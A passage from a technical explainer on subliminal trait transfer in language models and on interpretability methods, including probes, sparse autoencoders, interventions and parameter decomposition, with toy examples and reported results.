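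The theorem assumes plain gradient descent on all the weights, so the effect in language models would need a different explanation if it depended on low-rank training or Adam. Later experiments suggest that it depends on neither. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) traced the peak in transfer at intermediate ranks to the use of one learning rate for all ranks, although low ranks need a larger one. With the learning rate tuned for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank increased.

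The amount of data explained most of the remaining disagreement. When trained on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, adapters of every rank and full fine-tuning all transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect as adding new lists.

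SGD also worked with a much larger learning rate and enough different examples. At 4,500 training steps, Feng and colleagues found transfer with SGD from 100,000 different lists but not from 10,000 lists repeated thirty times. AdamW transferred the preference even from the repeated lists, which may be why the choice of optimiser had seemed decisive. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer with both SGD and full fine-tuning in a 160-million-parameter model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that, in a vision-language model, transfer weakened only slightly between ranks 8 and 256, and that fully fine-tuned students of a teacher with a preference for cats still generated cats more often than the original model.

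Low rank is therefore better understood as aiding transfer than causing it. Feng and colleagues found that penalising the size of the adapter's weights had a similar effect. A rank-256 student trained on 10,000 lists barely acquired the preference without a penalty, but with one it acquired the preference about as strongly as a rank-8 student. They argue that a restricted student cannot easily memorise the individual lists, so it adopts a simple change that fits many of them at once, such as a preference for cats. Whatever the reason, limiting a model's movement in parameter space made its behaviour on unrelated questions change more.

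Whether a researcher notices this change depends on the probe inputs. Using Qwen's default system prompt, Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that had a preference for wolves. With the same prompt, the student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% for the original model. With an empty system prompt, the figure was only 12.9%, so a test without the default prompt could miss almost all of what the student had learned. For two other animals, cats and eagles, switching off the adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the default prompt removed most of the effect.

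## Looking for features in activations and in weights

The steering-vector explanation of subliminal learning treats a preference for cats as a direction in the residual stream. Researchers often look for features, the properties of the input that a network represents, as directions of this kind. But finding a direction in a layer shows only what information the layer holds. Researchers need other evidence to determine what the network does with that information and which weights carry out the computation.

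In both A and D, for example, the first neuron is active exactly when x is positive. At x = 1, it adds 2 to A's output but subtracts 1 from D's, so the same feature has opposite effects.

### Linear probes

A linear probe predicts a property of the input from a layer's activations h as wᵀh + b, with w and b learned from labelled examples. For the hidden layer of A, the weights w = (1, −1) with b = 0 recover the input exactly, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. The same probe works on D.

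Nielsen and colleagues used probes to detect the loss of bird attributes in distilled models. A successful probe shows that a linear readout could extract a property, but not that the network uses it. Suppose A had a second input z and a third neuron that computed ReLU(z) but had a readout weight of zero. A probe could read positive values of z from the hidden layer, although z would never affect the output.

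Probes also need a baseline, because the layers of an untrained network often preserve much of the information in the input. A linear probe can fail even when the information is present, because the layer may hold it in a form that only a nonlinear readout can extract.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find properties that someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without labels, by approximating each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An encoder computes a non-negative strength zᵢ for each dictionary direction dᵢ, and a decoder adds the directions up:

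z = ReLU(Eh + c), ĥ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts E, c, b and the directions to minimise

average over inputs of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises using many directions at once. The directions are fixed at length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the second term just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. The penalty still makes the strengths slightly too small. If h has length 1 and lies along a single dictionary direction, the best strength is 1 − λ/2 rather than 1. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest strengths.

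The dictionary usually has many more directions than the layer has neurons. Researchers interpret a direction by reading the texts where it is strongest. A low loss shows only that a few directions at a time are enough to approximate the activations. An autoencoder trained on A's hidden layer would work equally well on D's.

The entries in a dictionary also depend on its size. Suppose a layer represents two features as perpendicular directions of length 1, and some inputs have both. With one dictionary entry per feature, the strengths for such an input sum to 2. A third entry halfway between them can represent the pair with a strength of 1.41. A larger dictionary may therefore gain an entry for "both features" even if the network never treats the pair as a unit. Broad features can also split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows.

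*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports this growth in transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. As the dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 entries, the number of entries in use rose almost in proportion, and a geometric check indicated that most of the new entries were splits of existing features.

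The features a dictionary learns also depend on the random seed. If a layer has three equally common, perpendicular features and the dictionary has only two entries, it can represent any two of them equally well, and which two it learns depends on its starting weights. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose compared dictionaries of about 131,000 entries trained with different seeds on one layer of Llama 3 8B, and found that only about 30% of the features were shared. So a dictionary can usefully describe a layer without listing all of its features.

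### Intervening on activations

A researcher can test whether the network uses a feature by changing the activations and running the later layers on the result. Subtracting zᵢdᵢ from h removes one autoencoder feature. At x = 1, removing the first neuron's activation lowers A's output from 2 to 0 and raises D's from −1 to 0. Removing the unused neuron for z does not change the output. This test distinguishes features that a probe or autoencoder could not tell apart. Blank and colleagues obtained the same kind of evidence when they removed a direction from the teacher and stopped most of the transfer.

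An intervention can mislead if it produces activations that the network never normally has, as in the stitching example where D's readout received negative values from ReLU neurons. A null result can also mislead, because another part of the network may compensate. The activation that remains after "removing a direction" also depends on the choice of inner product. Even a clean result shows only that the later layers respond to the feature, and doesn't identify the weights that produce it or respond to it.

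### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition looks for mechanisms in the weights themselves. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write a trained network's weight vector θ as a sum of vectors P₁, P₂ and so on, called parameter components. The components should meet three conditions:

- They sum to θ.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any given input.
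- Each is as simple as possible, which means that it involves few layers and that its matrices have low rank. A matrix of rank one reads a single direction and writes to a single direction.

Network A splits into (1, 0, 2, 0) and (0, −1, 0, 1), which sum to (1, −1, 2, 1). The first component alone gives the right output for positive x, and the second alone gives it for negative x. D splits into (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, −1, 0, 1). The first neuron's different effect in A and D is now visible, because each component includes the readout weight as well as the incoming weight.

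Attribution-based parameter decomposition trains the components with a loss for each condition. For every input, it estimates each component's importance from the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, keeps the k most important components, and trains these to reproduce the original output. The estimate is approximate. At x = 1, the inner product of A's gradient, (2, 0, 1, 0), with A's first component is 4, but removing that component lowers the output by only 2. To keep the components simple, the method penalises Σ σᵖ, the sum of the singular values of the active components' matrices, each raised to a power p between 0 and 1. This sum stands in for the rank, which gradient descent cannot minimise directly.

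Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they knew. One network compressed five inputs into two hidden dimensions and then reconstructed them. Such a network stores features in superposition, meaning it represents more features than it has dimensions. The components the method found matched the weights for the individual inputs almost exactly in direction, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11% too short. A standard matrix factorisation could have found at most two components, because the weight matrix has rank two.

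Another network had to compute x + ReLU(x) separately for 100 inputs using only 50 neurons. The method found a component for each of the 100 functions, even though the functions shared neurons. Removing half of the components barely changed the output if those for the active inputs remained, but changed it greatly otherwise. Some components also partly computed a second function, and this was more common when the 50 neurons were split between two layers.

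These results are encouraging, but the method was hard to use. Every component took up as much memory as the whole network, and the results depended heavily on choosing the right k in advance.

### Random removal

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the cost by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents, which one can later group into full components. A small trained network predicts the causal importance g of each subcomponent on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). Training then multiplies each subcomponent by

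m = g + (1 − g)·r, with r drawn at random between 0 and 1

A necessary subcomponent stays intact, while an unimportant one can shrink by any amount. The output must stay close to the original, and a penalty pushes all importances towards zero.

The random amounts guard against a false decomposition. Suppose someone split A's first incoming weight, 1, into 1, 5 and −5. Removing the last two together leaves the output at x = 1 unchanged, so they look unimportant. But removing only the −5 makes the weight 6 and the output 12. A subcomponent counts as unimportant only if one can remove it in any combination with the others.

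In the earlier toy networks, the stochastic method recovered the known mechanisms without shrinking them. It also recovered the known mechanisms in two harder toy networks, on which the attribution-based method had performed poorly.

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) extended the method to attention. They first decomposed a two-layer transformer that had learned to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy the token that followed it. The method recovered the two expected steps, with a single subcomponent in each query and key matrix.

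Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 Small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. Of the 96 active subcomponents, two in the first feed-forward layer were specific to Bryant's name and one to Woods's. Suppressing the directions for one athlete made the model much less likely to predict that athlete's sport and had little effect on its prediction for the other. Because the effects were so isolated, they suggest that the model may store the facts in these weights. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous golfer, and they take this as a sign that the edit removed the link from athlete to sport but not the reverse link. However, that question does not contain his name, so the result would be the same if the edit had only impaired the model's recognition of the name.

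### Adversarial removal in a language model

Removing subcomponents at random may miss the few combinations that change the output most. Adversarial parameter decomposition, a 2026 method by Bushnaq and colleagues, therefore also uses gradient ascent to find the permitted amounts of removal that have the largest effect, and trains the subcomponents to reduce that effect.

The method also penalises subcomponents that are important on many inputs, because one rank-one matrix can serve two unrelated purposes. In Network A, for example, the incoming weights, 1 and −1, form a single rank-one matrix that passes positive inputs to one neuron and negative inputs to the other. In some of their decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues noticed similar subcomponents, whose role depended on the sign of the activation they read.

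They applied the method to a four-layer transformer that they had trained on a large collection of text. It has 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They split its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, 205 were important at each token position. Doubling or quadrupling the number of available subcomponents did not increase the number in use, in contrast to the transcoders.

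The next table compares the original model with versions that use only the subcomponents. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones reduced at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
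| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Using only the important subcomponents raises perplexity by about 26%, so they account for much of what the model does but miss a good deal of what it learned later in training. The decomposition is also only moderately robust. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 when the search for damaging removals ran for 20 steps, and 25.3 when it ran for 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness may be undesirable, because an adversary can combine many tiny effects that a useful explanation should leave out, but they do not know how much robustness is enough.

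Several subcomponents had identifiable roles. In the second layer, one query and one key subcomponent together directed attention to recent tokens, and removing the query subcomponent reduced that attention. Both had weights in several attention heads, so studying one head at a time would have split the mechanism into pieces.

In another example, "The princess lost her crown", the model gave "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". One pathway carried information about gender from "princess" to "lost" through the last attention layer, and another detected the verb and raised the probability of pronouns like "her". On their own, six subcomponents along these pathways predicted "her" with a probability of 0.895. But when the search could choose how much of the other subcomponents to restore, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set of 150 subcomponents kept it at 0.443 in the same test. The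 six subcomponents are sufficient to produce the answer when all the others are absent, but they do not fully explain how the model arrives at it. Many studies of circuits in language models test only this kind of sufficiency.

The pathways come from gradients, which estimate how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular prompt. The gradients do not give the function that connects the two, so one cannot calculate the output from the diagram without running the model.

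The computation required is still a barrier to decomposing the weights of larger models. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey propose decomposing only the parts of a model used for selected inputs and grouping the rest into one large component. They report reproducible circuits in toy models and small language models.

### Parameter components and symmetry

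Raw weights are hard to compare because many weight vectors compute the same function. The same could be true of components, which are also vectors in parameter space. Reordering neurons, rescaling them, rotating the residual stream and making invertible changes inside attention heads all multiply the weight matrices by fixed invertible matrices. Each change is therefore a linear map T on parameter space, with these consequences:

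1. If the components P_c sum to θ, the transformed components TP_c sum to the transformed weights Tθ.
2. If m_c is the fraction of each component that remains after removal, then Σ m_c·TP_c = T(Σ m_c·P_c). T never changes the function, so removing the same fractions has the same effect before and after the transformation.
3. Each input therefore needs the same components as before.
4. Multiplying a matrix by invertible matrices does not change its rank, so rank-one subcomponents remain rank-one.

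For example, A's first component, (1, 0, 2, 0), becomes (10, 0, 0.2, 0) in C, and both networks need it exactly when x is positive.

The attribution-based method's simplicity penalty does not have this property. Reordering and rotation preserve singular values, but rescaling does not. With p = ½, the penalty for A's first component is √1 + √2 ≈ 2.41, and for C's it is √10 + √0.2 ≈ 3.61.

This can change which decomposition counts as simpler. Suppose two neurons have incoming weights (2, 1) and (1, 2), and an input needs both of them. Splitting the matrix by neuron gives a penalty of 2.99, while splitting it by its singular directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), gives 2.73. If the first neuron's incoming weights are multiplied by ten, the same two splits have penalties of 6.22 and 7.28, so the split by neuron becomes simpler. The readout weights do not affect the comparison, because one can divide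 them in the same way for both splits.

The stochastic and adversarial methods mostly avoid this problem by limiting every subcomponent to rank one. They still depend somewhat on coordinates because they penalise the squared difference between the weights and the sum of the subcomponents. An error of a given size in the first readout weight adds the same penalty in A and C, although it affects C's output ten times as much. Gradient descent also does not commute with rescaling, so training could find different components for the two networks even if the ideal solutions correspond.

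Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness. Rotating the activations rotates the dictionary without changing its loss, but rescaling a neuron changes how much its reconstruction errors count toward the loss.

| Property | After reordering or rotation | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Components sum to the weights | Yes | Yes |
| Components needed on each input | Same | Same |
| Rank of each component | Same | Same |
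| Penalty on singular values | Same | Can change |
| Squared error between weights and sum | Same | Can change |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | Same | Can change |

Redundancies that exist only at particular weights can change how a network computes the same function. With biases, for example, one can move D's hidden kink from x = 0 to x = 1. The output at x = 0.5 then depends on the first neuron in the original network and on the second in the altered one. Because the two networks carry out the computation differently, no fixed transformation relates their components, and a decomposition describes one set of weights rather than the function.

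Components from separately trained networks are also no easier to compare as vectors than the weights they came from, because the neurons are still in different orders. One can instead compare the inputs on which each component is important, since these do not depend on neuron order.

### Components that read and write features

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, combine the two approaches. They split a weight matrix W into rank-one components uvᵀ, where v is the direction that the component reads and u is the one it writes. A sparse autoencoder on the residual stream decides which components are on. Each autoencoder feature controls one component, so the component has a label in representation space. If gᵢ is 1 when feature i is active and 0 otherwise, training minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

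‖Wx − Σ gᵢ(vᵢᵀx)uᵢ‖², the error in the matrix's output

‖h − ĥ‖², the autoencoder's error in reconstructing the residual stream

The components need only reproduce the matrix's output on the training text. Cao and colleagues dropped the first of the original three conditions, that the components sum to the weights, after finding that the additional objectives of the adversarial method had mixed or negative effects. Their decomposition may therefore fail to reproduce the matrix's output on activations unlike those the training text produces.

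They compared their method with the adversarial one on a single matrix in each of three models. They tested whether each component responded to a coherent set of texts by having a language model pick out an unrelated example, a task on which guessing would score 0.20. In the editing test, they removed components from the weights and measured how far the effects were confined to a target feature, compared with removing random components.

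| Model | Coherence: activation-grounded | Coherence: adversarial | Editing: activation-grounded | Editing: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.68 | 0.37 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.20 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 | 6.7 | 0.9 |

The coherence scores are weak evidence about the weights, because each component is active exactly when its autoencoder feature is active. A good autoencoder would produce high scores regardless of the weights. The editing results are more informative, because Cao and colleagues measured the effects with an autoencoder they had trained separately.

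The comparison is still one-sided in some ways. Cao and colleagues ran the competing method themselves, and Bushnaq and colleagues had found its subcomponents about as coherent as ordinary transcoder features in a small model, after ignoring importances below 0.1. Cao and colleagues tried similar thresholds and still found scores near chance on the two larger models. They attribute part of the difference between the methods to their local training signal, the error at the matrix's own output. But adding this signal to the adversarial method raised its coherence by at most 0.06, so most of the difference must have another cause.

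Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 Small. They looked for a known circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. Their components matched several of the circuit's known steps, including detecting repeated names. Removing one query-key pair from the weights strongly reduced the attention pattern that keeps the model from choosing the repeated name. Some components, such as one that responded to any token after a name, were broader than the known mechanisms.

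### The case for activations and the case for weights

Those who favour analysing weights argue that activations show what a network represents but not how it computes it. Goodfire, the company where several parameter-decomposition researchers work, gives the example of a "Paris feature". Finding one is informative, but it does not explain how the model builds the feature or uses it afterwards. Bushnaq and colleagues add that a transcoder is a different, wider network that may compute things the original layer cannot. By contrast, every combination of parameter components is a possible setting of the original weights.

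Cao and colleagues argue for using activations because a matrix can be split in many ways, and the weights alone do not determine which split the model uses. This is a strong objection to factorising a matrix without any data, but a weaker one to the stochastic and adversarial methods, which also run the network on data to decide which components matter. Scale is currently a better argument for activations. The adversarial method's main result is for a model with 67 million parameters, while researchers routinely train autoencoders on models with billions. The activation-grounded method worked on an eight-billion-parameter model, but only on one of its matrices.

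Editing a model is a practical test of whether decomposing its weights is worth the extra effort. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the write direction of one subcomponent so that their model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, and it needed no training examples beyond those used for the decomposition. A LoRA adapter trained on ten examples changed the surrounding text less but had larger side effects on text in general. With 947 examples, LoRA did better than the edit on both measures. The researchers chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to them, so less isolated behaviour may be harder to edit.
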